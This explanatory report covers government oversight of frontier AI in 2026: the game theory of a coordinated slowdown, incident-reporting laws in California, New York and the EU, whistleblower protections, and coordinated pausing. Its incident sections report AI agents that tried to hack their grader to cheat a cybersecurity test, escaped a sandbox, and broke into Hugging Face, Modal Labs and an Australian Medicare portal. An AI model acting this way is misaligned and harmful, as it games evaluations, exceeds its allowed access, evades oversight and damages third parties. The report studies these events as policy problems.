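# Government capacity to oversee frontier AI and to help developers slow down together

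## Why AI developers find it hard to slow down together

A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence models. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes these frontier models as large general-purpose systems that can handle the most complex tasks. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and several Chinese companies are close behind.

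Frontier AI developers compete for customers, investors and researchers, and each tries to release better models sooner than the rest. During 2026, many of their staff, and then several of their leaders, began to argue that the models were improving faster than anyone could make them safe. They proposed a *coordinated slowdown*, in which several developers slow capability gains at the same time, each on condition that the others do too. This is hard to arrange because each company needs some reason to believe that its rivals are slowing down, and it cannot see inside their data centers. Governments can provide some of that assurance, and they can also change what a company stands to gain by not slowing down with the others.

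The proposal stems from a worry about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on June 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, and called for a mechanism that would let developers around the world pause together. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents did this to score higher on a cybersecurity test. That same month, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes both companies and countries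 as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing deliberately.

### Slowing, pausing and stopping

Since September 2026, *pacing* has been the usual word for slowing capability gains without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive defines it as continuing training and technical progress while companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators confirm that they have (Amodei, 2026). Aligning a model means making it behave as its developers and users intend. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling the date at which developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability, which an official could measure more easily.

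A pause is stricter than a slowdown, since it stops capability gains altogether for a limited time. In the AI Futures Project's version, companies would devote all their *compute*, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, to serving customers with existing models. The project's slowdown alternative would reserve perhaps 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving about 5% for building better models. Stopping is stricter still and has no built-in end date. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, cites Senator Bernie Sanders's push to make the most advanced AI illegal.

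The three differ in how easy they are to verify. During a pause, any frontier training run is a breach. Under pacing, the parties have to agree on a speed, find a way to measure it, and resolve disputes over whether a company trained a better model too soon. Pacing is therefore harder to verify, but it requires companies to give up less, which is probably why their leaders endorsed it.

### The weekend of September 12 and 13, 2026

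Amodei published the essay on September 12, a few days after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning about AI. Amodei gave two reasons for a change of mind. The first was that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

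The essay sets out three steps. In the first, each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to verify its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step regardless of what its rivals did. In the second, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would help, including through legislation and an antitrust waiver. The third step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

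By Berkowitz's account, the leaders of three rival companies agreed within nine hours. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" at about 11 a.m. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed at 12:30 p.m. In an interview released the same day, Altman said OpenAI had too much safety work to do to go public that year. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said that the direction was correct and that the details needed working through. Berkowitz noted that it was not yet clear whether the four agreed on what "slow" meant.

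David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs the White House advisory council on science and technology, answered them late that night. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the weekend's statements would be "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to steer a regulator towards the interests of the companies it oversees. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports Sacks's argument that these leaders set the pace of development themselves and have the power to reduce it.

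On Sunday President Donald Trump rejected the idea. He conceded that the government could "put guardrails", but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" that he said were describing things that would not happen. He also said that the United States led China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI wins". In Congress, the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, proposed one big meeting with industry leaders, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for decisive action. Superville and Tang found no concrete steps in either man's remarks. The next morning Trump posted that the only control AI needed was "a strong and smart president", and that his administration already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*).

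### A game with two companies

Sacks's dare raises the question of what stops the leading companies from slowing down if the people who run them all want to. A simple game-theory model gives two different answers, depending on the value of one number.

Suppose two companies must each choose whether to slow down or race before knowing the other's choice. Each values the possible outcomes as follows, counting profit, safety and everything else it cares about. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order and rough spacing matter.

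| The company's own payoff | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows** | 4 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 3 | 2 |

Both companies prefer mutual slowing. If each expects the other to slow, neither gains by racing instead, because its payoff would fall from 4 to 3. But mutual racing is also stable, because a company that slows while its rival races drops from 2 to 0. This is an *assurance problem*, in which each company would slow down if it were confident that the other would, but lacks that confidence.

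How much confidence does it need? Let p be the probability, in the company's own estimate, that its rival will slow.

- Slowing is worth 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p.
- Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2.

Slowing is the better choice when 4p > p + 2, that is, when p, the probability that the rival slows, is above 2/3. A company that has no idea what its rival will do, and so sets p at 1/2, expects a payoff of 2 from slowing and 2.5 from racing. So it races, even though it would prefer that both slowed. Its rival is making the same calculation, so p depends partly on what the company thinks its rival believes about it. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said that one reason he signed *Pacing the Frontier* was that the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary.

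The more companies there are, the more confident each must be in every rival before it slows down. Suppose there are four, and one company that keeps racing is enough to undo the benefit for the rest. Each company must then be two-thirds sure that all three rivals will slow down, which requires about 87% confidence in each one if it judges them independently. The real number of parties may be larger. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes a passage in which Anthropic wrote that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced developers in several countries.

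If the reward for racing alone rises from 3 to 5 and everything else stays the same, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 3p + 2, which exceeds 4p for every possible value of p. Trust no longer helps, because even a company that is certain its rival will slow gains 1 by racing. Both companies race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by slowing. Game theorists call this second game a prisoner's dilemma.

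Axios used that name for the developers' situation in July, but its description, in which everyone may be safer slowing together while anyone who slows alone risks defeat, fits both games. The games differ in whether a company that knew its rivals had slowed would still want to race. The September declarations suggest that it would not, though declarations are easy to make. But if "whoever wins AI wins" is even roughly true, the reward for racing alone is very large. Recursive self-improvement adds to that reward, since a company could use today's lead to build a bigger one. The reward probably differs from company to company, and it may also change with events. Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause its own training, which suggests that a company alarmed by a recent incident will sometimes slow down alone.

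Sacks has a good point about the first game, because a public promise that all the companies make at once might raise p above 2/3 without help from the federal government. Altman seemed to take a similar view of at least part of the problem when he said, in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. In the second game the same promise would not help, and the companies need someone who can penalize racing.

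Suppose, then, that an authority detects a company that races with probability q, and fines it an amount F, measured in the same units as the payoffs. The expected penalty is qF. With the reward for racing alone still at 5:

- If the rival slows, slowing brings 4 and racing brings 5 − qF. Mutual slowing holds once qF reaches 1.
- If the rival races, slowing brings 0 and racing brings 2 − qF. Slowing is best whatever the rival does once qF reaches 2.

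When the expected penalty qF is between 1 and 2, the game is an assurance problem again, and a company slows if p is above 2 − qF. It must be 80% sure that its rival will slow if the expected penalty is 1.2, but only 50% sure if it is 1.5. An authority that catches half of all violations needs a penalty of 2 to reach the first threshold and 4 to reach the second. One that catches a tenth needs penalties of 10 and 20, and companies may not believe it would impose penalties that severe. To reach the second threshold, the authority must fine a company that races even when everybody else is racing. Companies that police one another by retaliation cannot do this.

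### Earlier models, and what governments can change

Researchers modelled this kind of race long before it became intense. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, each of which can improve its chance of finishing first by skimping on safety precautions. In their model, the danger of a disaster rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them, especially when taking risks counts for more than skill. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats the race as a problem of cooperation between companies. It lists five things that make cooperation more likely, each corresponding to a quantity in the game above: more trust in the other side (p), a higher value on cooperating together (the 4), a smaller loss from cooperating alone (the 0),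 a smaller gain from exploiting a cooperator (the 3 or 5), and a lower value on everyone defecting (the 2).

Most measures a government might take would affect one or more of those quantities. Reporting requirements and government tests of new models change companies' beliefs about each other by giving them evidence. Permission to discuss plans with competitors also affects those beliefs, because companies whose lawyers forbid such discussions have few ways to reassure one another. Evaluators inside a company raise the chance that somebody notices a breach, which is why Anthropic's unilateral commitment matters even though it does not by itself slow anything down. Fines and orders to halt training provide the penalty. Limits on the pace of development reduce what a company can gain from a rival's restraint. A rule that reserves compute for customers reduces the loss from slowing down by letting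 a company that slows keep earning money.

The disagreement between Sacks and the companies looks narrower in these terms than it did that weekend. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wants product liability, rather than a system of government approval, to discipline AI companies. Liability is a penalty, but it applies only after someone has been harmed and a court has traced the harm to its source. A company that races and has no accident pays nothing, so liability deters carelessness better than it deters speed. Sacks also favors transparency and audit standards, provided that the auditors are truly independent of the AI companies, according to *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report of an interview he gave to Bloomberg on September 14. In the game, this means he supports a higher q. He objected to companies asking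 for an antitrust exemption in return for making their own products safe, which he saw as bargaining.

*Racing to the precipice* complicates the case for openness because, in its model, the danger increases as teams know more about one another's capabilities. In the two-company game, by contrast, knowledge is what makes mutual slowing possible. The two results concern different knowledge, since learning that a rival is keeping to an agreement gives a company a reason to keep to it too, while learning that the rival is a few weeks ahead gives it a reason to cut corners. It is difficult to share whether a company is complying without revealing something about its progress, because an evaluator who can confirm that the company has slowed will also know how far it has got. An authority can avoid part of this problem by collecting the details in confidence and publishing only whether each company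 is complying.

### The case against slowing, and the replies

The game assumes that both companies prefer to slow down together. Many people think companies should not prefer this, or that the public should not want them to.

Amodei acknowledges the harm a slowdown would do as forcefully as its opponents do. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so a delay of a year or two would mean that some people die before a cure arrives, as his own father did by a few years. Money is also at stake, since Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on optimism about AI. Amodei replies that progress would still seem fast, and that the extra time would now be useful. He thought a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because the models of the day were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently in the world, and studying them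 would have taught researchers little about dangerous ones. Current models do misbehave, in ways that researchers can examine. Whether that justifies the delay depends on how much a year of such research reduces the risk, and nobody has a good estimate.

Others doubt that there is much risk to reduce. Sacks called the alarm "a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Some academics were sceptical for different reasons. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, describing the big companies as jumping on a "hype train". The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa expected AI simply to keep progressing, perhaps faster and perhaps not. But the July break-in did happen, and several of the people raising the alarm have commercial reasons to keep quiet. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports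 that OpenAI's chief scientist said in September that no developer had solved alignment well enough to go on scaling at full speed. The break-in did little economic damage, however, and a captured internet remains a forecast.

Part of this dispute is about what "fast" means. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the newsletter author thezvi observes that opponents of the July statement want AI to go fast, but the speed they picture is extreme only by historical standards. People who expect no runaway acceleration lose little by accepting a limit that matters only if it happens. The AI Futures Project applies this reasoning in a proposal that would make companies wait some months, perhaps nine, after training a model before using it for AI research. The delay would have a large effect if AI were rapidly improving AI and a much smaller one if it were not, so sceptics might accept it.

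Critics on the left and right also question the companies' motives. *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (Hallas, 2026) reports a suspicion that safety rules would push aside American companies that favor open-source models, which anyone can download and run. On the left, *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown for financial reasons, because they are spending investors' money very quickly. Even if either suspicion is correct, the agents that broke into Hugging Face are no less dangerous. Doubts about the companies' motives are more relevant to who should write and enforce the rules than to whether developers should slow down.

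The objection that carried most weight in Washington was that slowing down could lose the United States its lead in AI. Garekar (2026) writes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that the president sees this lead as a central part of the contest with China and wants as little regulation as possible in order to keep it. Amodei accepts much of this argument, and holds that democracies can slow only by as much as their lead over China allows. He adds, in the ABC News report, that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. The AI Futures Project goes further and argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies, which learn from the outputs of American models and could steal their designs, would have less to copy. That argument holds only while Chinese developers depend on American work, and if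 they advance through their own research, an American slowdown would just let them catch up.

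## Reporting requirements and incident disclosure

The simplest way for a government to find out what AI developers are doing is to make them report it. California and the European Union now do this, and New York will from January 1, 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Legislators wrote these laws mainly to give governments early warning of catastrophes, so the reports cover only some of what a company needs to know before it will slow down alongside a rival.

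### A report under California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. The law (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used for later refinements. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

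A company must file a report when it discovers a *critical safety incident*, which can be any of four things:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) without permission, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury.
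- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A risk is "catastrophic" only if a single incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

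A company has 15 days from discovering an incident to notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The report can be short. It gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports, so the victim of an attack does not have to wait for the developer to file one.

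The Office of Emergency Services must review every report from a developer. The office and the attorney general may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the office will publish an annual summary that combines details of the incidents and omits the companies' names.

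SB 53 does not empower the authority to make a developer fix, pause or withdraw a model after an incident is reported. A company that causes a disaster meets its reporting duty if it reports the disaster within fifteen days. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own *frontier AI framework*, the document it must publish on how it assesses and limits such risks. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the act sets no penalty for ignoring it.

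Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group made the first accusation that a developer had violated it. The group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore the law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026).

### New York and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on March 27, 2026, with amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, which the New York State Senate publishes, defines a frontier model and a critical safety incident in nearly the same way as California's law. But it gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when the developer knows enough to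 reasonably believe that one has occurred, even if it is not yet certain.

Reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a statement naming its main owners and a contact person, and pay a share of the office's costs. The office can also write rules that require further reports. This may be the law's most useful feature for a coordinated slowdown, since officials could ask for new kinds of information without waiting for the legislature.

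The EU's AI Act covers more models, because it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Serious harm to one person's health, to property or to the environment counts as a serious incident, even if the damage is far below $1 billion.

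The Act's Code of Practice, which companies may sign to demonstrate compliance, sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. It then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Most leading Western developers signed the Code in 2025, although Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

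| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations |
| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
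| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million in California and about $300 million in the EU. The European Commission can also restrict a model's availability, which neither state law allows its regulator to do. An American developer deciding whether to report an embarrassing incident to California probably worries more about publicity and lawsuits than about the fine.

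### What rivals would need to know

If several developers agreed to slow down, each would want to know, before continuing to hold back, whether the others were planning a larger training run, how much compute they had, whether they were using an unreleased model to speed up their research, and what their safety tests had found. Incident reports don't directly provide this information, and a developer could break the agreement for a year without causing an incident.

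Other reporting duties come closer. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, came closest of all.

| Information | California and New York | European Union | 2023 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned training runs | No | Notice within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed 10²⁵ operations | Yes |
| Compute | No | Amount used in training, on request | Location and capacity of large clusters |
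| Internal use of unreleased models | Summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | Only within a model's wider risk assessment | No separate duty |
| Safety results | Published summary when a large developer releases a model | Report to the AI Office when a developer releases a model | Results of adversarial testing |

The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. It required the Commerce Department to collect reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and on computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size running perfectly would reach the model threshold in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days. In practice it would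 take longer, but the government would have known which buildings could produce a frontier model within weeks, and someone checking a slowdown today would want that list.

Internal use is the largest gap in the current state laws. Recursive self-improvement happens inside a company, and a developer can do a lot of it before releasing anything. SB 53 requires the detailed public report only when the developer makes a model available to outsiders. Before that, a large developer sends Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary doesn't have to include how much research the model is doing or how quickly its successor is improving. California also lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule for sending these summaries, while New York allows this only if its office agrees.

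Even full reports would do little for trust between rival developers if only the government knew what was in them. California collects the details in confidence, and SB 53 does not require the state to announce which companies are complying. The state's annual report will not name companies, so developers will learn from it how many incidents occurred across the industry but nothing about any particular competitor.

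If a developer wrote a commitment to slow down into its frontier AI framework as a way of limiting catastrophic risk, SB 53 would require it to comply, and a breach would expose it to a penalty. The law's drafters probably didn't have this use in mind. The guarantee would be weak, because the maximum penalty is $1 million and the developer can rewrite its framework at any time, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Still, rivals could check the framework and would find out within a month if the commitment were removed.

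### The incidents of 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face was the first serious test of California's SB 53. OpenAI's models carried out the attack while trying to cheat on a hacking test, for which OpenAI had turned off their safety filters. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI did not have to report the attack to the state, because the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes safety tests of the kind OpenAI was running.

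The exclusion is narrower than that account suggests. It covers tests "designed to elicit" deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking. A model that breaks out of its test environment to cheat is arguably deceiving its developer, but the state would also have to show that catastrophic risk had materially increased. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that officials said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. By September, according to Pho, he was arguing that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it.

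In a second case, on June 18, an OpenAI model entered a Medicare statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which administers Australia's public health insurance. The model had found a way to make the server run its instructions without an account or password. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the incident may also have compromised three other government systems.

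OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach on September 10, 84 days after it happened, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a timeline drawn from press reports and OpenAI's own statement, dates the discovery to mid-August, when OpenAI was reviewing older records because of the Hugging Face attack. So nobody at the company knew about the breach for roughly 58 days, and the company then investigated for about 26 days before telling the government. It later said that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

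Neither state law would have required a report, since the breach caused no death, injury or catastrophic loss. If a report had been required and OpenAI discovered the breach on August 15, notice would have been due by August 18 under a 72-hour rule, August 20 under the Code's five-day rule, and August 30 under California's 15-day rule. Any of these deadlines would have shortened the 26-day delay after discovery, but none would have affected the 58 days before it, because a developer cannot report a breach it hasn't detected. Similarly, in July, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test.

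A notice to California's government would not have automatically reached Australia's. SB 53 lets officials forward reports to the federal government and to state bodies, but does not mention foreign governments. New York's broader wording, "other governmental entities", might include them.

The government was slow as well. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on September 11. Services Australia notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, on September 15 and first contacted OpenAI for details on September 22. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that also show delays in Canberra. A 72-hour reporting deadline helps little if the authority takes twelve days to ask its first question.

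By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). That was much more than the law required. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports the allegation that experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times. OpenAI itself gave that figure to the attorney general's office, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The two figures may count different kinds of event, and some of the 80 may have been trivial. If they count the same kind and California is right, OpenAI had published fewer than a quarter of the cases it knew about.

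In August, 15 states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation the same month and served a subpoena on September 29, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). California's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. OpenAI may still rebut this in court. The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, which is unreasonable interference with the rights of the public. Both types of claim are much older than SB 53, and neither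 requires 50 casualties.

### Silence, secrets and unread reports

A developer that looks hard for incidents and reports them can look worse than one that does neither. When KQED wrote about the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. The other companies may have had none, missed them, or kept them quiet, and a rival deciding whom to trust cannot tell which. After November's lawsuit, a general counsel might reasonably conclude that reporting a large number of incidents to the state is a mistake.

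Aviation has a partial solution to this. American pilots can avoid some penalties by promptly reporting their unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. An AI regulator could offer companies similar protection for reporting near misses, while keeping full penalties for concealing them. That would not help with incidents serious enough to justify prosecution, but most of the 80 were presumably less serious.

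Developers have a stronger case for secrecy when reports describe how a model works. SB 53 lets them redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, if they explain each redaction where they can and keep the full version for five years. xAI is suing over a separate California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. It calls that law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). This objection is weaker for confidential reports to Emergency Services, because competitors can't read them, but a leak from an office that held every developer's reports would be unusually damaging.

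If a company doesn't disclose a problem, its employees may be the only people who can. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from retaliating against a *covered employee* who reports a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. In court, an employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, to a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

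The protection covers few people, though, because it applies only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this restriction to late amendments. An engineer who discovers that the company has secretly started a training run in breach of a slowdown agreement would probably not be covered. California's general whistleblower law might still apply, but only if the secret run broke a law, and breaking a voluntary agreement is usually not illegal. This part of SB 53 also protects only disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues, so it does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist or a rival company.

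New York's amended act has no whistleblower section. In May 2026, Connecticut passed whistleblower protections for people who work on frontier models, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The EU has extended its general whistleblower rules to breaches of the AI Act.

Lowering the thresholds would bring in incidents that the present laws miss, but it would also produce far more reports, and someone would have to decide which ones need attention that day. One developer lost control of its agents about 80 times, if the complaint is accurate, and one escape can involve thousands of separate actions. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 in its own case. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to carrying out SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list this sorting among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They argue that the state must also ensure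 that it hears enough about serious incidents. To do both, the state needs staff who understand the reports.

### Whether Congress should replace the state laws

The Trump administration favors *preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law, which could remove much of this system. According to the National Law Review, Hochul first signed the RAISE Act days after the president signed an order targeting state regulation of AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, however, so a lasting change would have to come from Congress.

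On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that laws about the use or deployment of models would have survived. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards. The draft would have preempted California's training-data law, which xAI is fighting.

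The draft would have set higher penalties than the state laws, making large developers liable for up to $1 million per day. A violation that lasted a month could have cost $30 million, compared with $1 million in California. The draft would also have applied the same rules to every large developer in the country. This would help companies trying to slow down together, because each would know that its American rivals faced the same duties and penalties.

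Opponents worried more about what states would be unable to do next. Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that the bill would turn the current floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". The Hugging Face attack supports that concern. It took place the month after the draft appeared and exposed a gap in SB 53 that few people had noticed. California can amend its own law to close the gap, but under a three-year preemption it would have needed Congress to act. Congress had yet to pass even the first version, though members were working on further federal bills in late 2026.

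California and New York already let their officials accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own, if the federal rule is at least as strict. In that case, New York asks only for copies of the reports. Congress could therefore give developers one national form without suspending any state law. That would satisfy companies that mainly object to duplicate reporting, but not those who want to keep states from regulating AI development at all. The June draft would have stopped states from passing laws such as a limit on the pace of development.

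## Government testing of models before release

Developers usually file incident reports after something has gone wrong. Testing can find a danger sooner, and developers can agree in advance on what they will all do if a test finds one. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work.

Suppose several developers agree to run the same test of whether their models can break into a well-defended company network without human help. If any model can, every developer stops training stronger ones until it has better safeguards. Each company still has to trust its rivals to keep the agreement, but it no longer has to guess when they will slow down or what would persuade them to, because the trigger is a specific test result that all of them can see.

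### Coordinated pausing

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme in which developers evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model turns out to have one, its developer pauses certain research and development, and the other developers learn of the result and pause related work. Researchers then study the capability and put precautions in place. Work resumes only when the developers meet agreed safety thresholds.

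Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to get developers to pause when a model fails its tests. Developers could pause voluntarily, with only public pressure to hold them to it, or they could sign an agreement to pause. They could let a single auditor test all their models and agree to pause if any model fails. Or the law could require both the tests and the pause.

The scheme gives developers a better reason to test honestly, because a bad result hurts a company less if its rivals have to pause too.

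Alaga and Schuett thought the scheme promising but saw practical and legal obstacles, above all competition law, because rivals would be agreeing to hold back their work. Deciding which work counts as "related" is also hard. If one company's model turns out to be good at hacking, a company six months behind might have to stop work on a model that is still harmless. It would reasonably ask why, but if it continued, it would catch up. Notifying rivals also tells them that the capability is within reach. Developers outside the agreement can ignore it.

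OpenAI went through part of this sequence alone in August 2026. Its policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets levels of capability that require stronger safeguards. After internal tests of an upcoming model, Astra, OpenAI concluded on August 6 that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The policy required OpenAI to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company also stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks, according to Miranda's *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (2026).

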